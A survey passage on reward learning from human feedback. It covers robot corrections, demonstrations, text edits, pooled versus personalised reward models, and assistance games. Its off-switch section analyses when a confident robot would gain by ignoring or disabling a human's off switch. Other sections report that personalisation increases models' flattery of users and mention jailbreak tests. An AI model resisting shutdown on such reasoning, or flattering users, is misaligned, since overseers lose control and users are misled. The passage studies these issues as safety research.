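The third step is Jain's rule with a step size:

θ ← θ + α · [Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)]

Suppose the two features are the cup's height above the table and its tilt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The planned path scores (0.5, 0.2), and the person pushes the arm down without tilting the cup, which gives (0.2, 0.2). With a step size of 1, the weights change by (−0.3, 0). Height now counts more against a path, so the arm stays lower for the rest of the task. It would also stay lower over a second table where the person had never corrected it.

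Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the noisy-choice model, with an added cost for effort:

P(pushed path) ∝ exp( θ · Φ(pushed path) − λ · ‖pushed path − planned path‖² )

The last term, in which λ sets the penalty on effort, makes large changes to the path less likely, since people prefer not to push hard. If the robot's initial uncertainty about the weights follows a bell curve with variance α, the rule closely approximates the most probable weights after a push. The robot should therefore take larger steps when its initial weights are less certain. The effort term drops out because it does not depend on θ.

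Jeon and colleagues distinguish this kind of correction from Jain's improvements by the alternatives the person had. An improvement in effect compares the robot's path with the user's. A physical correction is a choice among all the pushes the person could have made, so stopping at a height of 0.2 is also evidence that the person did not want 0.1. The fast, approximate version of the calculation loses this information because it compares the pushed path only with the planned one.

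The method keeps a single best guess at the weights instead of a full probability distribution, because the robot arm has to respond while the person is still pushing. In a small simulation by Losey and colleagues, a version that kept a distribution did only slightly better.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested this method in the ten-person study that included the laptop task. Compared with the spring-like controller, learning from pushes reduced the force people used and the time they spent pushing, and kept the cup closer to the intended path (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale for how well the arm understood what they wanted, people gave the learning arm 5.1 and the spring-like one 1.7. They found the learning arm no more predictable, and one person said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

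These conditions were favourable because the experimenters chose the goal and showed it to participants beforehand, the robot already had the relevant features, and only one weight was wrong in each task. The study shows that people can communicate a preference by pushing the robot, but the robot did not have to learn what a particular person liked.

### Clumsy pushes

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints in a way that changes only one feature. Suppose the person in the example lowers the cup to 0.2 but accidentally tilts it to 0.4. The difference in features is now (−0.3, +0.2), so the rule also shifts the robot's learned preference toward tilted cups. The person then has to correct this with another push.

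Losey, Bajcsy, Dragan and colleagues tried learning one feature at a time. Their robot assumes that each push is meant to correct a single feature, and it learns only from the one that changed most. In the example, it keeps the change of −0.3 for height and discards the +0.2 for tilt. This fails if the push accidentally changes another feature more than the intended one. If the cup had tilted to 0.6, the robot would have learned only that the person likes tilt.

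In a simulation, a person tried to lower the cup but tended to pull it towards their body as well. The robot needed corrections in an average of 5.2 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.6 when it updated one weight at a time.

Twelve people then tried both versions on a real robot arm. When the height and the tilt both needed correcting, learning one feature at a time gave more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time version was better at leaving the tilt unchanged but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo, although they did not push for less time or with less force. Participants knew which version they were using, which may have affected their ratings.

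A person may also push the robot to correct something that is not on its list of features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes a test based on effort. If an easier push would have changed the known features by the same amount, the person probably meant something else, and the robot should learn less from that push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses the problem that earlier methods interpret each push separately. Someone who lifts the arm over a vase and then lowers it again has expressed one preference, but under the simple rule the two pushes may cancel out.

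### Demonstrations and comparisons in one belief

Corrections start from something the robot already does. For a robot that knows nothing about the task, Palan and colleagues proposed DemPref in 2019, which learns from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Both update the same belief about the reward weights w:

belief(w) ∝ exp( β · w · Φ(demonstration) ) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

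Here β is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, which can be lower than the one for answers.

An invented example shows how a demonstration and an answer to a question combine. A robot starts with equal probabilities that its owner cares mainly about avoiding the laptop, keeping the cup low or speed. The owner gives a shaky demonstration that goes around the laptop, fairly low and slowly, which changes the probabilities to 50%, 40% and 10%. The robot then asks a question that the owner would answer "A" 90% of the time if they cared mainly about the laptop, 10% if about height and 50% if about speed. The owner answers "A", which raises the laptop probability to 83%. Without the demonstration, the same answer would have raised it only to 60%.

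In simulations, the system learned as much from one demonstration and ten questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. On a simulated Fetch arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan attributes to their low quality. Several poor demonstrations can make the system confident in the wrong weights, and later questions then have to correct the error.

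*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives a proof that demonstrations should come first when the robot chooses its questions by information gain. A demonstration is equally informative at any point, because the person gives it without regard to what the robot knows. A question is more informative if the robot already has a rough idea of the reward when choosing it. Starting with demonstrations therefore yields at least as much information as starting with questions. The argument assumes that the demonstration would be the same in either case, but a person who has just watched fifteen pairs of robot movements might well give a better one.

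Jeon and colleagues found the same order in simulations where the system chose which kind of feedback to request. It selected demonstrations while it had little information and comparisons later.

DemPref also did better than five demonstrations alone in a test where 15 people taught a Fetch robot. The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach its target. It had learned to give too much weight to avoiding an obstacle, and in one test layout the obstacle was closer than it had been in training. People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

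Other researchers have added more kinds of feedback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that earlier methods for combining feedback either needed prior information about the task or had to run reinforcement learning to find the best path, which is a practical problem when a person is standing beside the robot. Jeon and colleagues note that a person's choice of feedback is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it probably thinks a nudge would not be enough.

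### Supervised training followed by comparisons

InstructGPT's training resembled DemPref mainly in using demonstrations first, in the form of example answers, and comparisons second. The example answers trained the language model, the comparisons trained the reward model, and no step combined both kinds of feedback into one estimate of what people want.

Suppose the example answers always admit uncertainty, but no pair that annotators compare differs in whether it does so. In DemPref, the demonstrations would raise the weight on admitting uncertainty. In the language-model procedure, the reward model gets no direct training signal about it and may score it either way. Reinforcement learning could then remove the behavior even though every demonstrator had shown it.

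The KL penalty offers some protection because it keeps the trained model close to the supervised one, which acts as a prior over answers rather than reward functions. This prior makes cautious answers more likely, but it gives the reward model no information about how much caution is worth compared with, say, brevity.

In 2018, Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and others, some of whom had worked on the 2017 RLHF paper, combined demonstrations and comparisons more closely to learn Atari games. According to Jeon and colleagues, Ibarz's team first trained the reward model on demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. Palan cites this work but uses simple weighted rewards and chosen questions, so that a robot's user has to give less feedback. RLHF researchers had therefore already combined demonstrations and comparisons before DemPref, but the standard language-model procedure left out a reward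 learned from both.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, note that researchers often add the supervised objective to the preference objective and train on both at once. With direct preference optimisation, the language model's probabilities define an implied reward, so the supervised and preference data both adjust that same reward.

### Edited answers

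Some developers do collect corrections to text. According to Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, for some prompts annotators edited the better of two answers to improve it. Meta then ranked the edited answer first, the original second and the rejected answer last. In Jeon's terms this is an improvement, since the edited answer counts as better than the original but not as the best possible. The ranking does not record what the annotator changed or why. A model trained on thousands of such edits may learn a general pattern, but it does not separately estimate the preference behind each edit.

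Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, come much closer to the robotics approach. They start from the observation that people already edit what a writing assistant produces, and that these edits cost nothing to collect. Their system, CIPHER, assumes that a hidden preference explains each edit, and tries to put it into words:

1. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier documents and combines the preferences it inferred from them.
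2. It adds the combined description to the prompt, and the language model writes a draft.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is substantial, the language model writes a description of a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points". If the user changed little or nothing, the system keeps the description it used.

The language model itself never changes. Training a separate copy for each user would be expensive, and Gao and colleagues point out that it could invalidate the safety testing that the original model passed.

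An inferred description works much like a robot's new reward weights, in that it changes how the system handles documents the user has never edited. The user can also read and correct a description more easily than a list of weights. Text has no short list of features, and the descriptions partly make up for this because the language model proposes a relevant feature after each edit.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 rounds for each task. GPT-4 played the user, with preferences that the researchers had written for each type of document, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". It edited a draft only if the draft did not satisfy the preference. CIPHER needed less editing than the methods they compared it with, and the preferences it inferred were significantly similar to the real ones. However, real users also fix typos, change their minds and make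 accidental edits, which are the equivalent of tilting the cup. Even a deliberate edit can be ambiguous. If someone turns a long paragraph into four short bullet points, they may like bullet points, short texts or both. CIPHER records one explanation and does not keep a probability for each alternative.

### Three ways to use an edit

Misra and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CIPHER, returned to training the model itself. They point out that a developer can learn from the same edit in three ways:

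- **As target text.** The model learns to imitate the edited answer. This works badly if users stop editing once the answer is good enough, because the model then imitates a half-corrected text.
- **As a preferred answer.** The edited answer only has to be better than the original. The pair then goes into a method such as direct preference optimisation.
- **As a cost.** A model learns to predict how many tokens the user will have to change, and reinforcement learning reduces that number.

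In Jain's experiments, treating each improved path as ideal worked much worse, which is a reason to prefer the second use to the first. For text, Misra and colleagues prove that none of the three is always best, because the best choice depends on the users, the data and the kind of model. The weakness of the third use is that the length of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. Deleting the word "not" changes one token and may reverse the meaning of a contract, while reformatting a list can change dozens of tokens and matter very little. Bajcsy's robot also had a penalty for human effort, but it learned its weights from the direction of the change in features, not from how hard the person had worked.

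To analyse these methods, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. They assume that

P(user changes y into y′) / P(user changes y′ into y) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

where π* is the best policy under their objective. If the best policy is nine times as likely to write y′ as y, users turn y into y′ nine times as often as the reverse. When the original model is equally likely to write either text, an observed pair has y′ as the edited version 90% of the time. This makes the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model. Like the robot's model of a push, it treats a correction as a noisy choice, but here the choice is between whole texts, with no list of features to show what the user cared about.

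They propose training several models, including one for each use of the edits, and letting a simple trial-and-error rule choose among them once people are using the system. The rule favours the model whose answers need the least editing but occasionally tries the others. On tasks adapted from Gao's, this combination did better than any single use of the edits, and it coped better when the new users edited differently from the old ones. The rule learns which model suits the current users but does not form a new estimate of their preferences.

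### Saying what is wrong

An annotator can also explain a correction in words. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the parts of an answer they liked and disliked, and to say why. The language model rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, from left to right, and each new version was paired with the previous one as a training comparison. An answer with three disliked parts therefore yielded four versions, including the original, and three comparisons.

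Training on these chains worked better than training on ordinary comparisons or complete rewrites. The likely reason is similar to the argument for learning one feature at a time from a push. When two versions differ in a single passage, it is much clearer what made one better, whereas a complete rewrite changes many things at once, some of them for no good reason. An important difference is that the annotator explicitly marks what should change, while the robot has to guess what the person meant to change.

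The method uses the annotator's reason to guide the rewrite, but trains the model on the pair of original and rewritten texts. If an annotator objects that a sentence is condescending, the model learns to prefer the new sentence to the old one. Whether it also becomes less condescending elsewhere depends on how well it generalises from many such pairs. CIPHER would instead try to write down the preference and apply it to the next document.

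## One user's reward and the pooled reward of many annotators

In most of the robotics research, the person who gives feedback is also the person the robot will serve. RLHF usually combines the answers of many hired annotators into one reward model without accounting for who gave which answer, and the resulting chatbot serves everyone.

When many annotators' choices are pooled, apparent noise can reflect different preferences as well as mistakes. If one person picks answer A on Monday and B on Tuesday, a mistake is a reasonable explanation, but two people who pick differently may both be right about what they want. The Bradley-Terry formula treats these cases alike. Suppose 70% of annotators pick A. Perhaps everyone prefers A by 0.85 points and 30% made a mistake, or perhaps 70% firmly want A and 30% firmly want B. If each annotator judges the pair once, the data are the same. The developer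 should give everyone A in the first case but find out who wants which answer in the second.

Real disagreement often resembles the second case. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as vague tasks and differing tastes in style, which challenges the usual assumption that they are noise. Some of the low agreement in Ziegler's 2019 experiments may therefore have come from differences in taste.

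### How mistakes reveal strength of preference

Suppose 51% of people prefer A by 0.2 points and 49% prefer B by 4. Averaged over everyone, B is ahead by 1.86 points. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 51% of comparisons and the pooled reward puts A first. If people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, those who prefer A pick it only 55% of the time, because they hardly care, while those who prefer B pick A only 2% of the time. A's share is then

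0.51 × 0.55 + 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.29

and the pooled reward puts B first. The mistakes let strength of preference into the result.

How much gets in depends on β. The last column of this table shows the gap that a developer who knew β would infer from A's share.

| How people choose | A's share | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 45% | B ahead by 1.84 |
| β = 1 | 29% | B ahead by 0.90 |
| β = 10 | 45% | B ahead by 0.02 |
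| No mistakes | 51% | A ahead |

When choices are very noisy, the inferred gap is almost exactly the true average. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight around zero, so averaging people's choice probabilities is nearly the same as averaging their preferences, although measuring the result precisely takes many more comparisons. At β = 10, even people with a mild preference usually choose accordingly, so most of the information about how strong their preferences are is lost. More careful annotators can therefore make the pooled reward a worse guide to what people want on average. This assumes that people make more mistakes when they care less. Someone who answers a fixed share of questions at random adds noise without revealing how much they care.

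Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average reward can be lost by pooling people's preferences. They point out that RLHF was designed with a single user in mind, and that fitting one reward to many people produces the preferences of a "mythical" user. They assume that every person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a parameter β. If each person answers only one question, then for any training method there is some population for which, at β = 5, the method achieves at most about 39% of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited people.

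Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than this limit requires. When the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the limit. Instead of using reward scores, it looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. These worst-case results don't measure how much existing chatbots lose.

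### What a pooled reward converges to

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had both written earlier papers with Dragan.

They assume that each choice is free of error once the hidden context is known, and they count random slips as hidden context too. They then consider a reward model that can give each answer any score and learns from unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. It ranks the answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that in this setting amounts to an answer's average chance of beating another answer. This happens because fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches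 the real one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Zermelo's chess ratings.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. A chatbot trained on their pooled preferences mentions the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

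The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer C is a clumsier paraphrase of B. If annotators compare only A and B, A wins with 60%. Once C is added to the dataset, B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, averaging 70%. A still averages 60%, so the reward model now ranks B first, even though people's preferences are unchanged. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies especially worrying for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer. They add that the Borda count favours answers nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate, and that its critics see this as a bias towards blandness.

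Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% who like A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A wins. Many developers have several annotators judge a pair and keep only the majority's verdict, which can seem like routine data cleaning. In the example, this changes the answer the chatbot will favour to A, because A wins both of its contests.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward usually ranks answers in the same order as the average reward when hidden context varies each answer's reward independently and in the same way. But they also prove that no method can recover that order in every case from pooled comparisons alone.

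### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer, and the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. An answer that people disagree about gets a large spread. A developer can then choose cautiously, for instance by ranking answers by the score they would exceed 99% of the time. An answer with a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 gets −0.3 on this measure, and one with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2 gets 0.5, so the less divisive answer wins.

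Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model was not given this information. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the mix of standards.

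They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. A second version of their method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, did so in 32% of cases when it used the average score and 13% when it used the cautious score. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

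A spread of scores shows that people disagree, but not who wants what. In the Pell Grant example, the cautious score could make matters worse, because the people who find the information useful are a minority.

### Robots with more than one teacher

Roboticists had the same problem when they combined data from several people. Bıyık gives a driving example in which either of two styles would avoid an accident, but a policy learned from a mixture of both would probably fail because it would combine them.

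Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, had a Fetch robot put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one has some space but is for cooked meals, and the bottom one is nearly empty but is for toys. People reasonably disagree about where the banana should go. The system assumes that there are several reward functions, each a weighted sum of features, and that each answer comes from one of them:

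P(answer) = α₁ · P(answer | reward 1) + α₂ · P(answer | reward 2) + …

It learns both the reward weights and the shares α without data on who gave which answer. Myers and colleagues point out that the same driver may be timid one day and aggressive on another when in a hurry, so sorting the data by person, though simpler, could still mix different rewards.

Comparisons of two options are not enough for this. Suppose half of a group ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second group, half rank them middle, top, bottom and half rank them in the reverse order. Every pair of shelves splits each group 50–50, so no number of anonymous comparisons can tell the groups apart. Complete rankings can, because the first group puts the middle shelf second and the second group puts the top shelf second. The system therefore asks for rankings. In theory, rankings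 of six trajectories are enough to separate two reward functions, and rankings of eight trajectories are enough to separate six.

Splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, discards the information that could have separated groups of annotators.

In simulations with 100 pairs of users, a model with two reward functions became more accurate with each ranking, while a model with one barely improved. Myers and colleagues then recruited 26 people in pairs to rank videos of the Fetch robot, and 24 others to rank Lunar Lander flights while following one of two hidden instructions. Choosing questions by information gain required about 10% fewer rankings for the robot and 35% fewer for Lunar Lander than choosing them at random. A drawback is that the designer has to decide in advance how many reward functions to look for.

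### A reward model for each user

If a developer keeps track of who answered, several comparisons from the same person can take the place of a long ranking. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use this to give each user a reward:

1. A network called an encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, that describes the user.
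2. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the same answer can get different scores for different users: P(A over B) = σ( r(A, z) − r(B, z) ).
3. Training adjusts both networks to predict the user's other choices, with a KL penalty that keeps the distribution over z from becoming too specific.

The policy also takes z as an input, so a new user only has to answer a few questions and nobody has to retrain the model.

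Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so one user's scores may be far larger than another's. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others, which is in effect a Borda count for a single person.

They tested the method on simulated robots and on language models. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, the pooled reward sent it to a wrong location, while their method did about as well as one that knew each user's goal. Choosing questions by information gain, a criterion from Bıyık and Sadigh's research, halved the number of questions in the robot tasks. This is a well-documented case of a robotics idea entering a method for language models, though they did not test this way of choosing questions on text.

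For text, they measured how often each reward model predicted a user's choice:

| Users and base model | Pooled | Spread of scores | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of user, Llama 2 | 47% | 50% | 76% |
| Two types of user, GPT-2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Four types of user, GPT-2 | 53% | 53% | 61% |

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In the version with two types of user, one type always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed. A pooled model could hardly do better than guessing on those pairs. The test shows that the method can separate users who differ sharply, but it does not show how often real users differ that much.

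Bose and colleagues introduced low-rank reward modelling in 2025, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on it. This method is even closer to the one used for the robot that carried the coffee cup. It models each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few scores, with weights specific to that person. The system learns the scores from everyone's comparisons, whereas a roboticist would have listed the features by hand. For a new user, it only has to learn the weights, which takes very few comparisons.

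### What happens with real people

Individual rewards have a smaller advantage outside simulations. Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. A pooled reward model in *PEBS* (2026) correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 people whose data was not used to train it. In *EXACT* (2026), reward models fitted separately to each person's choices were right only 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the base model. The two studies used different models and test sets, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. But PRISM has only about 20 comparisons per person, which is very little for training a reward model.

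*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each with one answer that meets the asker's personal criteria and one that avoids them. Without any information about the user, the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 75.9% of the time in any subject area. This is well above chance, partly because what one person wants overlaps with what most people want. Human raters also found the answers that met the personal criteria somewhat more helpful in general. Among models that Ma and colleagues trained from the same 8-billion-parameter base, the pooled one scored 58% to 61% and Poddar's method 58% to 67%. Another personalised method, PAL, stayed at about 50%. The test has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed to learn from several. Adding a user's past questions to the input of a standard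 reward model made it worse.

The most direct test is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. They were an ordinary Llama model, a version fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences, a version that also learned a short code for each participant, and a version with a description of the participant in its prompt. Participants saw one reply from each and picked their favourite:

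| Version | First choice |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual codes | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. The further gain from individual codes was of borderline statistical significance, and participants rated the individual version only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Both versions outperformed the ordinary model partly because their replies were longer, but the individual version kept a clear advantage over it after a correction for length.

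Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions when it held the conversations itself. But it identified a participant's favourite only 40% of the time, even when it read their real conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. This is a reason for caution about personalisation methods tested only on simulated users.

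### Reasons to pool

The small gain from individual codes suggests that people share much of what they want from a chatbot. Robotics studies also found shared preferences, with most people who taught the simulated car ending up with similar weights. When people share preferences, pooling makes better use of scarce data and averages out individual mistakes.

Pooling can also protect people who are not giving feedback. One participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's study preferred a collision to leaving the road, and a real car that followed that preference would endanger other drivers. Similarly, a user who wants help harassing a former partner will consistently prefer answers that provide it, and an individual reward model would learn to score those answers highly. A pooled reward also reflects other people's preferences, though the Pell Grant example shows that the majority can ignore a minority's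 needs. A developer could personalise style and level of detail while keeping a shared standard for harm, but someone would still have to decide which preferences to personalise.

Personalisation also raises privacy concerns, because a personalised system has to store what it has inferred about each user, whereas a pooled one can discard names once training is over. Kirk and colleagues found that people considered it more acceptable for a system to learn from what users deliberately tell it, such as ratings, than to infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics. The average scores were 74 and 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking people to compare answers is among the methods they find most acceptable.

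The best-studied danger of personalising a model is that it will flatter its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with a user when they should have corrected or challenged the user. Adding a paragraph that described the user raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and a description of somebody else made little difference. The paper found only a weak tendency to favour agreeable answers in pooled preference data. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 36% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 25%. In a dataset from five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. The tendency was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

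Other studies also link user profiles to flattery, with qualifications. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the questions that produced flattery did so for most of the invented users, and that only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored profiles increased agreement, with exceptions that included Llama 4 Scout.

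This research concerns descriptions in a prompt, so it does not show that individual reward models would flatter more than pooled ones. In *PRISM-X*, both fine-tuned versions became more flattering, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated more flattering conversations higher even after correcting for length. Pooling does not remove the incentive to flatter, because that incentive comes from people's choices. An individual reward model could strengthen it for the users who most enjoy agreement, since no one else's answers would offset theirs.

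## Uncertainty about the reward while the system acts

A reward learned from people is an estimate, whether it comes from one user or thousands of annotators. RLHF developers usually fit the estimate, freeze it and train the language model to score as highly on it as possible. Roboticists at Berkeley proposed that a machine should instead track its uncertainty about the reward and keep learning from the person while it works.

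### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues expressed this proposal as a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). At every step, a person and a robot both act in the same world, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters θ, which only the person knows. Researchers now call such games *assistance games*.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would seek out coffee for itself every morning. In the game, the robot and its owner share a reward, so the robot is rewarded when the owner gets coffee. Sharing the reward also gives the owner a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask, without any added reward for teaching or asking.

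In an example from the paper, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, a person working alone would do best to make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes it is watching an expert, and starts with every θ equally likely, will infer only that θ is above 0.5. It will then make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will infer that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Expert demonstrations are therefore not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects them.

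*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises a practical objection to this kind of teaching. The person has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so an ordinary demonstration may be easier to give.

The idea also has origins outside Berkeley. Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who in 2012 had proposed comparing short stretches of behaviour, published a similar model of assistance with two colleagues in 2014. They treated the person as part of the robot's environment, whereas Hadfield-Menell's team made the person a player in a game with the robot, which gives the person a reason to teach it.

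### The off switch

The Berkeley group then used a smaller game to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the person. The robot can bypass the switch and act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

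Suppose that U is either +10 or −10. This table gives the average value of acting and of waiting, using invented numbers.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the person never errs, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting, because the person stops exactly the harmful actions. But the advantage of waiting shrinks from 3 points to nothing as the robot becomes confident. If the person sometimes errs, a confident robot does better by ignoring the switch. With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the person errs less often than the robot expects to err.

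The paper derives a general version for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U increases, so it measures how well the person's decisions track their interests. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and weakens when the expected value is high or the person is erratic.

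Sometimes the robot should not defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot needs to know whether it is dealing with a toddler. If it is 70% confident that its action is good and wrongly assumes that a perfectly reliable adult errs 40% of the time, it will act at once and lose an average of 3 points compared with deferring. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the robot's model of the human, and an error in that model can remove it.

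Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use. In the paper's simulations, extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and only then decide what to do.

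### A written reward as evidence

Berkeley researchers extended the argument to rewards that somebody has written down. A designer chooses a formula because it produces good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind, so it is weak evidence about any others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, model the designer's choice with the Boltzmann formula:

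P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β · average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training )

Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in training are then equally plausible, whichever one the designer wrote.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer's map has no lava, so the written reward does not penalise it. A robot that takes this reward literally will drive straight through any lava it meets later. With inverse reward design, the robot is unsure whether lava is bad, because a penalty for lava would have made no difference on the designer's map.

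A robot that is unsure of the reward for entering lava may still enter it. Suppose a path through lava saves 2 points, and the lava may be worth +5, 0 or −5, all equally likely. The average value of the lava is 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The short cut then scores 3 points less than the detour, so the robot goes around.

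The robot that was uncertain about its reward entered lava less often than the one that took the reward literally, even in a harder version where it saw only 50 raw sensor values and had no lava detector. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The method also has a drawback outside the tests, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers thought asking the designer follow-up questions would be a better use of the uncertainty.

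### What happens when the reward model is frozen

Standard RLHF collects no further human feedback during policy training. Assistance games partly justify this. If a robot will receive no more feedback, its best policy is to maximise the average reward under its belief, and a single reward function is enough for that. But a fitted reward network is one guess at the reward function rather than the average over all plausible ones. Suppose three reward networks fit all the labels equally well and give a strange new answer scores of +6, −1 and −5. Their average is 0, but a developer who happened to train only the first will push the language model toward that answer.

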